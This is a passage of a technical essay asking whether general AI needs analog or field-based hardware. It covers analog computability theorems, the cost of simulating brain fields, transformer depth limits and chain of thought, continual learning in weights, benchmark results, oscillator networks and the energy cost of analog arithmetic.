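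They also conjecture that memory limits the computing power of every physical system, even one that runs forever. Memory here means the most information the system can carry from one moment to the next. A single quantity between 0 and 1 with noise of about a thousandth can carry only about 10 bits.

### Differential equations and speed

The analog computers of the last century ran continuously instead of in steps. In 1941 Claude Shannon described them mathematically as networks of adders, multipliers, integrators and constants. The machine's variables y obey equations of the form y′ = p(y), where y′ is their rate of change and p is a polynomial, so each rate is a sum of products of the variables.

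Shannon's machine can compute exactly the functions a Turing machine can, if it is given time to settle on each answer, as digital computers are. People once thought it was weaker because Shannon required it to output a function's value for each moment at that moment. Under that requirement it cannot produce some familiar functions, such as the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

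*Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2016) extended this equivalence to efficiency. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A method that takes n³ steps on an n-bit input needs eight times as many when the input doubles in length. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs twice as many for every added bit, so it soon becomes impractical.

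Clock time is a poor measure of an analog machine's effort because the mathematics allows any speed-up. Multiplying every rate of change by a new variable z, which obeys z′ = z and so grows exponentially, cuts a calculation from a million seconds to about 14. But by the end z has grown from 1 to about a million, and if 1 volt represents 1, the circuit needs about a million volts. Bournez and colleagues instead measure effort by the length of the solution curve, the total distance the variables travel. The sped-up calculation still has a long curve, because z alone travels a distance of about a million. The researchers proved that an analog machine of this type can solve a problem with a curve of polynomial length exactly when a Turing machine can solve it in polynomial time.

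So if an ideal analog machine of Shannon's type could efficiently do what general intelligence requires, a digital machine could too. Analog computing of this type cannot make an exponentially hard problem easy. But a large fixed advantage, such as the thousandfold energy saving that Unconventional AI hopes for, is compatible with the theorem.

Ulmann and colleagues report a recent proof that a Turing machine's memory corresponds to the precision with which an analog machine has to maintain its quantities, so a computation that needs more memory on a Turing machine also needs more precision on an analog one. Most researchers expect quantum computers to be exponentially faster than digital ones at some problems, such as factoring large numbers, but quantum computers still can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

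### A wave that no program can calculate

Light, sound and electromagnetic fields vary across space as well as time, so they obey a different kind of equation from those in Shannon's machine. A 1981 theorem by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards seems to support the claim that a continuous machine can, in principle, compute what a digital one cannot. It describes a wave in three dimensions that is computable when it starts but not at a later time. A wave is computable here if a program can calculate its height at any point to any requested number of digits. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives a version in which the height is uncomputable even at a single known point and moment.

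The theorem depends on how waves focus. When a wave converges on a point from all sides, its height at that point depends on both the starting wave's height and its slope, and a computable function can have an uncomputable slope.

One way to build such a function is to give the starting wave a ripple for every program that eventually stops. If program n stops after s steps, its ripple has a slope of 2⁻ⁿ but a height of only 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ˢ⁾. To calculate the starting wave's height to within a millionth, a computer can run the first 20 programs for 20 steps each and ignore the remaining ripples, which are too low to matter. The starting wave is therefore computable. But a ripple's slope does not depend on how long its program takes to stop. At the focus, the slopes add up to a number whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't, and no program can calculate that number.

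In *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Weihrauch (2000) asked whether anyone could use the theorem to design a "wave computer" that beats the Turing machine. The answer depends on what people can measure and control. *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (Weihrauch and Zhong, 1999) proved that a program can calculate the later wave if it receives ever better approximations of both the heights and the slopes of the starting wave. In the ripple example, the starting slopes already contained the information that seemed to appear from nothing at the focus.

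They also proved that the later wave is computable on Sobolev spaces. These measure a wave by averages of its size and slope over a region instead of its exact height at each point. A single very narrow ripple hardly affects such an average. Real detectors have a finite size, so they also respond to a region.

nLab's *computable physics*, a page on a mathematics wiki, argues that a definition based on ever better approximations is closer to what physicists do, since each measurement gives only finitely many digits. In a later message in the *non-computable waves* thread, Weihrauch likewise assumed that an observer can establish only that a height or slope lies within certain limits.

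With such limits, the wave computer fails at the start. A wave maker that controls heights to within a millionth can't control whether a much lower ripple is present, yet that ripple may change the result at the focus. The answer would then reflect flaws in the wave maker rather than the halting problem. To control the slopes, its operator would already have to know which programs stop. Also, if the ripples narrow in proportion to 2⁻ˢ metres, a program that runs for just 40 steps gives a ripple far narrower than an atom. Even Kieu, who believes that physical processes can compute things that Turing machines cannot, says in *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* that a wave computer would need infinitely precise measurements and a real wave that follows the equation exactly.

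Measurement also affects how hard a computable wave is to calculate. In one dimension, the starting shape splits into two halves that move apart, and any starting velocity adds an integral, which is an area under a curve. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) proves that if a program can only calculate the starting velocity at chosen points, finding that area can be as hard as counting the solutions to a large puzzle. If the program instead receives the wave as a sum of pure frequencies, it can calculate the later wave in polynomial time. The difficulty appears only at high precision. A crude method that samples 2ⁿ points for n bits needs only about a thousand points for 10 bits, but about 10¹⁵ for 50 bits. Analog devices rarely have anything near 50 bits of precision, so a digital computer doesn't need that much to match one.

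### The cost of simulating the brain's field

These theorems don't rule out simulating an electromagnetic field on a digital computer, so the remaining issue is how much computing power that takes. A human brain occupies about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. A grid with points 0.1 millimetres apart has 1,000 points per cubic millimetre, or 1.2 billion for the whole brain. If the computer updates the field 10,000 times a second and needs 100 operations per point each time, it performs 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one Nvidia H100.

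The result depends heavily on the spacing, because halving it gives eight times as many points:

| Spacing | Updates per second | Operations per second | H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 1 |
| 0.1 mm | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 12 |
| 0.05 mm | 10,000 | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ | about 10 |
| 0.01 mm | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1,200 |
| 0.001 mm | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 1.2 million |

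McFadden estimates that one neuron's field reaches about 0.08 millimetres, so a spacing of 0.1 millimetres would blur the contributions of individual neurons. A spacing of 0.01 millimetres would separate them much better. Ten thousand updates a second are probably enough, since a nerve pulse lasts about a millisecond and would span ten updates.

Simulating the field as it spreads would take far more updates. At Hunt's figure of 50 kilometres per second, the field crosses 0.1 millimetres in 2 nanoseconds, so the computer would need 500 million updates a second, which would require about 60,000 H100s. But neurons change so much more slowly that a simulation can treat the field as adjusting to them instantly.

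Peak speed also understates how many chips the job needs, because of the memory wall. If the computer reads and writes one 4-byte number per point at each update, it moves 96 terabytes a second on the coarsest grid. That takes 12 B200 chips at 8 terabytes a second each, and a method that goes over the grid ten times per update would take 120. Twelve chips at a kilowatt each would use about $1.20 of electricity an hour.

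The simulation must also include the neurons that produce the field. The corrected version of Mishra's estimate is 14,000 to 143,000 H100s for the neurons alone. On the coarse grid, the field would add about 1 percent or less to that. On the 0.01-millimetre grid, it would take at least 12,000 B200s, so the field and the neurons would need similar amounts of computing power. The field would need most of the computing power only on a much finer grid, and a defender of the field view would have to explain why such fine detail matters in a warm, noisy brain.

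### A simulated field is not a field

One reply is that none of these simulations contains a field of the right kind. A digital model of a magnet doesn't attract iron filings, and a digital model of the brain's field is a list of numbers. If consciousness is a property of the physical field, as McFadden believes, even a perfect simulation could lack it. The theorems can't settle this because they concern only the outputs a machine can produce.

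The reply gives much less support to the claim that digital machines will lack ability. A correct proof or a good plan for freeing a rope is just as useful if it comes from a simulation. In McFadden's theory, the field influences behaviour by changing the timing of neurons' firing. A computer can calculate those changes, apply them to simulated neurons and use the neurons' output to drive the motors of a real robot. If the field doesn't affect that timing, it is hard to see how it could help anyone solve a problem.

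The claim of principle would still hold if the field affected neurons in a way that no program could calculate, even approximately. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that quantum processes in the brain may go beyond what Turing machines can compute, and Siegelmann and Sontag offered their networks as a possible answer to his challenge. But known physics provides little support for such an effect. According to nLab, Weihrauch and Zhong also proved that the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, is computable when a program receives increasingly accurate approximations of the starting data. Penrose himself thinks the explanation will require new physics.

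A physical field could still be better than a simulated one where speed matters. A robot whose simulated brain ran a thousand times too slowly could not catch a ball, though in about six weeks it could finish a proof that takes a person an hour.

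## Whether transformers lack something that generality needs

Some sceptics of scaling accept digital hardware but think the transformer lacks something that general AI needs. They point to the limited number of steps it computes for each token, to weights that stay fixed once training ends, and to mistakes on tasks that people find easy. If they are right, making transformers bigger will not be enough. That would favour analog hardware only if no other digital design could supply what is missing.

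### Tracking shuffled cups

Suppose someone hides a coin under the first of five cups and then swaps the cups in pairs. If the swaps are 1 with 3 and then 3 with 5, the coin ends in position 5. In the opposite order, the same swaps leave it in position 3. Since order matters, the obvious method is to follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this for a long list. It processes all the swaps in parallel, and if it has 32 layers, it can perform only 32 steps in succession before it answers, however many swaps there are.

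Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can do no more than a circuit of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have roughly as many bits as it takes to write down the length of the input, which for long inputs is more than real models use.

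Circuits of this kind are good at counting. They can work out whether a light is on after a thousand flips of its switch, because only the number of flips matters. But most computer scientists believe that they cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that this limit follows from the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the argument works. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the argument to tracking identical objects through a video.

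Experiments support the theory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers that had to answer immediately were correct about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports that two-layer and six-layer transformers got at most 14.4 percent of 40-move shuffles exactly right, even though their training included shuffles of that length. Merrill and colleagues found that a single-layer recurrent network could learn a closely related shuffling task.

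Transformers succeeded because they process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which lets them use thousands of chips efficiently. The same parallelism causes their weakness. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, which would make this a weakness of scaling in general.

The limit applies to lists of unlimited length, though, and real inputs are finite. A transformer can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 64 swaps take six rounds instead of 64. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that 32 layers are enough for lists of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, or four more layers each time the list doubles. Eighty layers would therefore cover a list that filled an input of 256,000 tokens, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and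 Sengupta, 2026) gives as an example of a large limit. The calculation shows only that suitable weights exist, but in Merrill and Sabharwal's training experiments the number of layers needed also grew with the logarithm of the length.

### Writing down the intermediate steps

Before answering, a transformer can write out the order of the cups after each swap, a method called chain of thought. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so it can handle one swap at a time, with all its layers available for each.

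*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton. Tracking the cups takes an automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add very little.

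So fixed depth doesn't support the claim that transformers lack, in principle, something that generality needs. It does make long chains of reasoning take a lot of computation, because each written token requires a pass through the whole model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, although the proofs described earlier suggest that today's models can sustain very long arguments.

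*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) makes a better objection. It calls written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing. In one example, a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first interpreted this as a river bank, but then answered that the same bank very likely had a cash machine. The paper explains that the model works out the word's meaning only in its later layers, so its early layers can't use that meaning when they process the next words and may fall back on the usual association between banks and cash.

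They concede that newer models make this mistake much less often. Writing something down does not guarantee that a model will use it. In a guessing game, Gemini 3 Thinking recorded 42 as its secret number, then replied "lower" when the player guessed 42.

Their remedy is recurrence, in which later layers send information back to earlier ones. The most popular version is the looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times. The gains so far look modest. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares looped and standard networks of 374 million parameters. The looped network's loss was 0.003 lower than the standard one's with 16 layers and 0.073 lower with 64. But the standard network's loss was 0.076 higher with 64 layers than with 24, its best depth, so the 64-layer looped network was no better than the 24-layer standard one.

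According to Mozer and colleagues, looping isn't enough for a model to keep track of something indefinitely; each token's late layers must also influence the next token's early layers. Training can then no longer process all the tokens in parallel. State-space models may offer a way around this. They carry a running summary from token to token, but the common versions update it too simply to track the cups. Merrill and colleagues let each token determine how the summary changes, and their modified network learned the shuffling task with one layer while remaining about as easy to run in parallel. They leave open whether it would work in a large language model. All these designs run on ordinary digital chips.

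### Weights that stay fixed

A deployed language model can use what someone told it earlier in a conversation because that text is still part of its input. Its weights normally don't change, so it starts the next conversation with no memory of the previous one unless another program has saved it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers this a major limitation, according to Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*. He still thinks general AI could emerge within a few years, but probably not just by scaling current language models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He thinks the world is far too complex for any agent to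 learn in advance, so agents have to keep correcting themselves. Neither his objection nor Goertzel's concerns digital computers.

Changing the weights is easy, but it is hard to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network already knew. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching a 4-billion-parameter language model twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. In the tests, the model had to use the facts as well as repeat them, for instance by explaining how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

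A model that learned twenty facts in sequence, each from one sentence repeated in two formats, could then answer only 1 percent of the questions about the first nineteen. When it learned each fact from 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46 percent. Retention depended on how the later facts were taught. In another test, the model learned one fact and then ten more. Its accuracy on the first fact was 8 to 9 percent if the later ten came as repeated sentences and 44 to 48 percent if they came as varied examples, regardless of how the first was taught.

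Forgotten facts were also not always fully erased. Even when the model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69 percent of the increase in probability that training had given the sentence stating that fact. Better training might make such traces usable again. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but 46 percent after twenty facts is far from a cure, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding that forgetting gets worse as models grow. *CLaaS* proposes replaying stored experiences from a model's use while updating it.

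Notes are a partial workaround. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact into the model's input instead of its weights, the model answered 91 percent of the questions correctly under a more lenient marking scheme. A model that writes and rereads its own notes can therefore retain a lot without learning in the usual sense. But notes take up space in the input, and they suit facts better than skills. Someone can read a full description of how to play the violin and still be unable to play it. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) contrasts language models with people, who learn over seconds, overnight and over months of practice.

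Analog hardware wouldn't remove this problem by itself. An array of memristors that adjusted shared weights by the same rule would forget in the same way, and the glass that Wright and colleagues propose could never change its weights.

Lasting learning could still make digital hardware more expensive, because it would interfere with batching. If every customer's model learned separately, a chip would have to read different weights for each customer. The extra cost would be very large if the whole network changed, but small if the differences fitted into a small add-on, like the ones O'Neill and colleagues trained for most of their facts before merging them into the model.

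### Mistakes on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model had failed it during development, and kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question.

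Kelly and colleagues then gave each question six times to each of 18 models, without search or other tools. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of single tries correctly. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Its single-try accuracy was 97.8 percent, which would have produced a score of about 70 percent if its mistakes had been random. It scored higher because it failed the same few questions nearly every time.

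Individual people who took the test got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on average. The best models therefore beat individual people on single tries, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that models got wrong and people got right. The people did not answer each question repeatedly, so their consistency is unknown, and a fair comparison might not favour them.

About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Longer reasoning helped little with this. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the stricter measure by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. People did best on images and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

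In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. One would expect this kind of error from a machine that relies on familiar patterns, but people make it too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgements about where objects are in a scene and how that changes when something moves. When movement changed which objects were nearer or farther, people were right only 54 percent of the time, and every wrong answer described the scene as it was before the movement.

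Models also did better than people on much of that test. On questions such as which object is closer to another, people scored 87.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2 percent. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near a given one, people scored 71.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6 percent. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but the scores make it hard to argue that transformers can't handle spatial relations at all.

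Perception is also improving quickly without any change in hardware. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reliably solved 30.5 percent of the vision families in *Humanity's First Exam*, and Claude Fable 5.2 reliably solved 62.4 percent. If transformers or digital chips fundamentally limited perception, scores would not normally rise this much from one version to the next.

Tests of longer tasks show similar progress but larger gaps. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then managed 2.5 percent, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks,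 and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A system that fails so often does not yet meet the definition of general AI. The failures could come from weak perception, too little practice or a lack of lasting learning, and the scores don't show which.

### Waves and oscillators in software

If transformers lack something that general AI needs, wave-like or synchronised activity is a reasonable candidate, since it is common in the brain. Researchers have already built such activity into neural networks that run on ordinary chips.

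In *Neural Wave Machines* (2023), Keller and Welling connected each unit of a recurrent network to its neighbours so that waves could travel across the network. It predicted the motion of simple physical systems more accurately than comparable designs, with fewer parameters. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), by Miyato and colleagues, replaces ordinary units with coupled oscillators. This helped networks separate the objects in an image without labels, resist deliberately misleading inputs and solve Sudoku puzzles. Separating objects is a version of the binding problem, which McFadden thinks only a physical field can solve, but synchrony between simulated oscillators helped with it in software.

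Song, Keller and colleagues, in *Kuramoto Orientation Diffusion Models*, used synchrony to generate images. An ordinary diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to each pixel. Song and colleagues treat each pixel as an oscillator whose phase represents its brightness. The oscillators pull on one another with a force proportional to the sine of their phase difference, and all of them are drawn towards a common phase, until the picture is nearly uniform. A neural network learns to reverse this process. The table gives a standard score for the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better. In the last column, the oscillators pull only on their neighbours.

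| Images | Steps | Ordinary diffusion | Coupled oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 100 | 104.9 | 67.5 |
| Fingerprints | 1,000 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| Textures | 100 | 38.3 | 18.5 |
| Textures | 1,000 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Ground surfaces | 100 | 114.9 | 92.9 |
| Ground surfaces | 1,000 | 33.8 | 30.6 |

On textures, the oscillators did better in 100 steps than ordinary diffusion did in 1,000. Textures consist of ridges, grains and other directional patterns, which synchrony tends to preserve. On CIFAR-10, a general set of small photographs, Song and colleagues describe their method only as competitive. Linking every oscillator to every other worked less well than linking neighbours on all three kinds of image in the table, which is mild evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from joining everything into a single whole.

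None of these networks comes close to general AI, and their gains are on narrow tasks. A more direct test would add something like a field to a transformer and see whether it could then track the cups. *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026) describes such an experiment, which put a simulated field of coupled, oscillating modules inside transformers of about 5 million parameters. The models were trained on shuffles of up to 12 moves and tested on up to 24. The paper's subtitle is "Certifiability, not Superiority", so the field does not appear to have given the transformers a clear advantage. *The Lagrangian Brain* describes another physics-inspired design, also a program, in which a chain of modules settles step by step into states that agree with their neighbours. It is meant to track shuffles of any length.

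If wave-like dynamics turn out to be essential, a digital machine can still run them. What matters is how much computation that takes, and it can be surprisingly little. Modeling a fingerprint image of 96 by 96 pixels takes 9,216 oscillators, one for each pixel. If each one pulls on every other, there are about 85 million pulls to calculate at every step. But when all the pulls are equally strong, they add up to a single pull towards the average phase. The computer can calculate that average once per step and apply it to each oscillator, which takes thousands of calculations instead of millions.

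The shortcut fails if every pair of oscillators has its own coupling strength, as might happen in a network that learned its couplings. The sine of a difference still splits into products of sines and cosines, though, so the calculation becomes two matrix multiplications, the operation AI chips do best. A million oscillators would have 10¹² couplings, about as many as a large language model has parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of six Nvidia B200 chips, and reading them all would take about 21 milliseconds per step. A physical array would not have to fetch its couplings from memory, so it could be much faster and use much less energy, but someone would have to build one with that many adjustable connections.

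## How much energy analog computation saves

Analog hardware can multiply and add with very little energy if the answer can be approximate. However, each extra bit of precision can quadruple the energy needed, while the energy for digital arithmetic grows much more slowly. The saving also depends on how much of a machine's energy goes into arithmetic, which can be well under 1 percent for a language model.

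### The energy cost of precision

Heat makes the charges in every circuit jiggle, and a signal has to stand out from this thermal noise. Linköping University's *Low Power Electronics*, a set of engineering exercises, derives the least energy this takes. Suppose a signal swings through V volts on a capacitor, a component that stores charge, with capacitance C. In each cycle the power supply delivers a charge of CV at V volts, which takes an energy of CV². The signal's mean square voltage is V²/8 and the noise's is kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Dividing one by the other gives a signal-to-noise ratio of CV²/8kT, so:

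energy per cycle = 8kT × signal-to-noise ratio

At room temperature, 8kT is 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. N bits of precision require a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5 × 4ᴺ. The minimum energy in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) is therefore about 0.013 at 4 bits, 3.3 at 8 bits and 830 at 12 bits. Each extra bit halves the noise voltage that the circuit can tolerate, which requires four times the capacitance.

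Other ways to gain precision take about as much energy. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) proposes repeating an operation and averaging the results, so that a network can use more energy on the layers that need it. Averaging four repeats halves the noise, which again adds one bit of precision for four times the energy. Mismatched components also cause errors, and according to ACM Queue, better-matched components have to be larger, which gives them more capacitance to charge.

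Splitting a number among several signals, as in the pulse counter described earlier, takes much less energy than using one signal. One signal with 16 bits of precision needs at least 213,000 femtojoules per cycle, but four 4-bit signals need only 0.05 femtojoules in total. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) mentions an experimental chip that adds 16-bit numbers this way.

### Where digital arithmetic becomes cheaper

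Digital circuits take this splitting to its limit, with one bit on each wire. At low precision, an analog wire that adds currents replaces many logic gates. At high precision, the same wire would need extremely low noise, and many noisier digital wires use less energy. Sarpeshkar's 1998 argument for mixing analog and digital rests on this trade-off. According to *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018), the number of gates in a digital multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes about four times as many gates, while the minimum analog energy rises 256-fold.

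The precision above which digital hardware uses less energy than analog depends on the technology and the task. The Linköping exercise finds that an analog filter and a digital one use equal energy at about 5 bits, but it assumes that switching one bit takes only 4kT. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, uses a figure of 0.3 femtojoules for a simple logic gate, about 18,000 times as much. With that figure, the crossover would move to about 13 bits, but only if the analog filter reached its theoretical minimum energy, which real circuits don't. Using more realistic estimates for both analog and digital hardware in neural networks, Murmann finds that analog has trouble competing above 6 or 7 bits.

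Digital arithmetic at low precision already uses little energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, laid out a digital circuit in current technology and simulated it gate by gate. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the product to a running sum took 246 femtojoules. Murmann cites only 75 femtojoules for 16-bit numbers in an older technology, and less than 10 for shorter numbers in newer ones. The figures vary partly because they depend on the number format and on how often the inputs change. For 4-bit numbers, Murmann estimates that a large analog array would use 3.8 femtojoules per operation. If one counts only arithmetic, that improves on digital by perhaps just a factor of two or three.

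An array of resistors can easily use more than that. In Murmann's example, applying half a volt across 10,000 ohms for 10 nanoseconds takes 250 femtojoules, about the same as the 8-bit digital circuit. A resistance a hundred times higher would cut this to 2.5 femtojoules, but it is hard to make such resistors with consistent values.

### Converting the answer to digital

An analog array that works with digital data needs converters at both ends. The input converters cost less per multiplication when each input goes to many columns of the array. At the output, one analog-to-digital converter reads the sum of a whole column. If the column has N rows, it divides the cost of one conversion among N multiplications. For numbers of B bits, Murmann's formulas put the cost per multiplication at:

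100 × (B + ½ log₂ N) / N + 0.001 × 4ᴮ femtojoules

The first part shrinks as the matrix grows, but the second does not depend on N at all:

| Rows in the array | Conversion per 4-bit multiplication | Conversion per 8-bit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 fJ | 128 fJ |
| 64 | 11 fJ | 83 fJ |
| 256 | 3.4 fJ | 70 fJ |
| 1,024 | 1.1 fJ | 67 fJ |
| 4,096 | 0.5 fJ | 66 fJ |

So a larger matrix saves much of the energy used for conversion at 4 bits but little at 8, because products of opposite sign partly cancel. With four times as many rows, the sum typically fills only half as much of the wire's voltage range. The converter must then distinguish voltages half as far apart, which takes four times the energy and offsets the saving from the extra rows. *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation* (Agarwal, Quach and colleagues, 2016) derives a similar limit from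 the noise in the resistors. The energy needed to read a column to a given precision grows in proportion to the number of rows when the products have mixed signs, but would stay the same if every product were positive.

Better converters would help, but engineers have worked on them for decades. *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators* (2023) plots 647 converter designs published since 1997. It calculates that cutting conversion energy 32-fold would require a converter more than ten times better than the best existing trade-offs between speed and power. It also argues that designers who lower precision to save conversion energy could usually lower it more easily in a digital chip.

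The case for analog is stronger when the data starts out analog. A camera or microphone normally digitises its signal before a network processes it. Fischer and colleagues report that conversion and digital processing use most of the energy in some sensing systems. An analog network could process the signal first and convert only the result, such as whether someone has spoken a wake word.

### Photons per multiplication

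Light is noisy even without heat, because it arrives in separate packets of energy called photons. A detector that should receive n photons typically counts √n too many or too few, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of n. By the same rule as before, a 7-bit answer needs about 25,000 photons. These photons carry the whole sum, so longer sums need fewer photons per multiplication: about 250 for a sum of 100 terms, and an average of a quarter of a photon for 100,000 terms.

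This works fully only if the products mostly have the same sign. When positive and negative products are equally common, they partly cancel, so the typical total grows only as the square root of their number, while the light from all of them contributes noise. The photons needed per multiplication then stop falling, as conversion energy does in an array of resistors.

Very small photon counts have led to comparisons with Landauer's limit, the least energy a conventional logic gate must lose when it discards a bit. For an 8-bit digital multiplier of about 60 gates, the limit is roughly 0.0002 femtojoules, little more than the energy of one infrared photon. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* suggests that an optical network could use less. That would be interesting physics, but it has little bearing on today's electricity bills, because the 8-bit circuit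 Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured uses more than a million times the limit.

The electronics around the light use much more energy than the light. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, 25,000 photons carry about 3 femtojoules. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unveils 7 bit, 175GS/s massively time-interleaved slope-ADC* (2026) describes a 7-bit converter that takes 175 billion samples a second and uses 2,200 femtojoules for each. Reading one result with it would take about 700 times as much energy as the light. If the result is a sum of 1,000 terms, the conversion uses only 2.2 femtojoules per multiplication, but the laser and the input converters add to that.

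### From an array to a whole machine

Suppose matrix arithmetic takes 80 percent of a machine's energy and analog hardware cuts that energy by a factor of 100. The arithmetic then takes 0.8 percent of the original total, and everything else still takes 20 percent. The machine uses 20.8 percent as much energy as before, a 4.8-fold reduction. If the arithmetic used no energy at all, the reduction would be fivefold.

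Published efficiency figures often leave out the other 20 percent. Murmann cites a small analog array that was about 4.5 times less efficient once its designers counted the energy used to access outside memory. Operations per joule can also mislead, because networks with very low precision usually need more weights. He cites a 1-bit chip that performs 230 trillion operations per joule and a 4-bit chip that performs 5.5 trillion, yet the two use nearly the same energy to produce a finished answer. Murmann thinks analog hardware built with standard chip technology could realistically be 5 to 10 times more efficient than custom digital hardware, but only if designers consider the whole system.

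The strongest argument for analog arrays is that they save energy in reading memory, more than in arithmetic. A digital memory reads one row at a time and recharges its column wires for each one. An analog crossbar uses all its rows at once, so it charges the columns only once. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an array with N rows can use about N times less energy than a digital memory of the same size, as long as charging the wires uses most of the energy. Digital designers can get part of this saving by dividing the memory into smaller blocks with a processor beside each, or most of it by building the weights into the chip, as Taalas does.

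### The energy of a language model

For a language model, the energy saved on arithmetic alone can be tiny. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are developing a rival digital chip, analysed Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with about 16,000 tokens of earlier text. The model performs 3.6 billion multiplications per token, which use 0.89 millijoules in total at 246 femtojoules each. Nvidia's B300 chip used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user and 347 when serving sixteen. Nearly all of that energy went on moving data and on the overheads of general-purpose hardware and software, so eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would have saved less than 0.3 percent. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that carefully tuned software would roughly halve the gap.

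That result applies to a small model with few users. When a large model serves many users, batching raises arithmetic's share of the energy use. An H100 at full speed uses about 700 femtojoules per 8-bit multiplication. If arithmetic accounts for 246 of those, eliminating its energy use would cut the chip's total by about a third.

Analog hardware can do better by keeping the weights in place, but this doesn't help with attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. As with hard-wired digital chips, the data for that step changes constantly and can't be built in. In Qwen3-1.7B, the weights account for 1.72 billion multiplications per token at any length of text, while attention needs more as the text grows:

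| Earlier tokens | Share of multiplications that use weights | Total saving if those become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 94 percent | 14 times |
| about 16,000 | 48 percent | 1.9 times |

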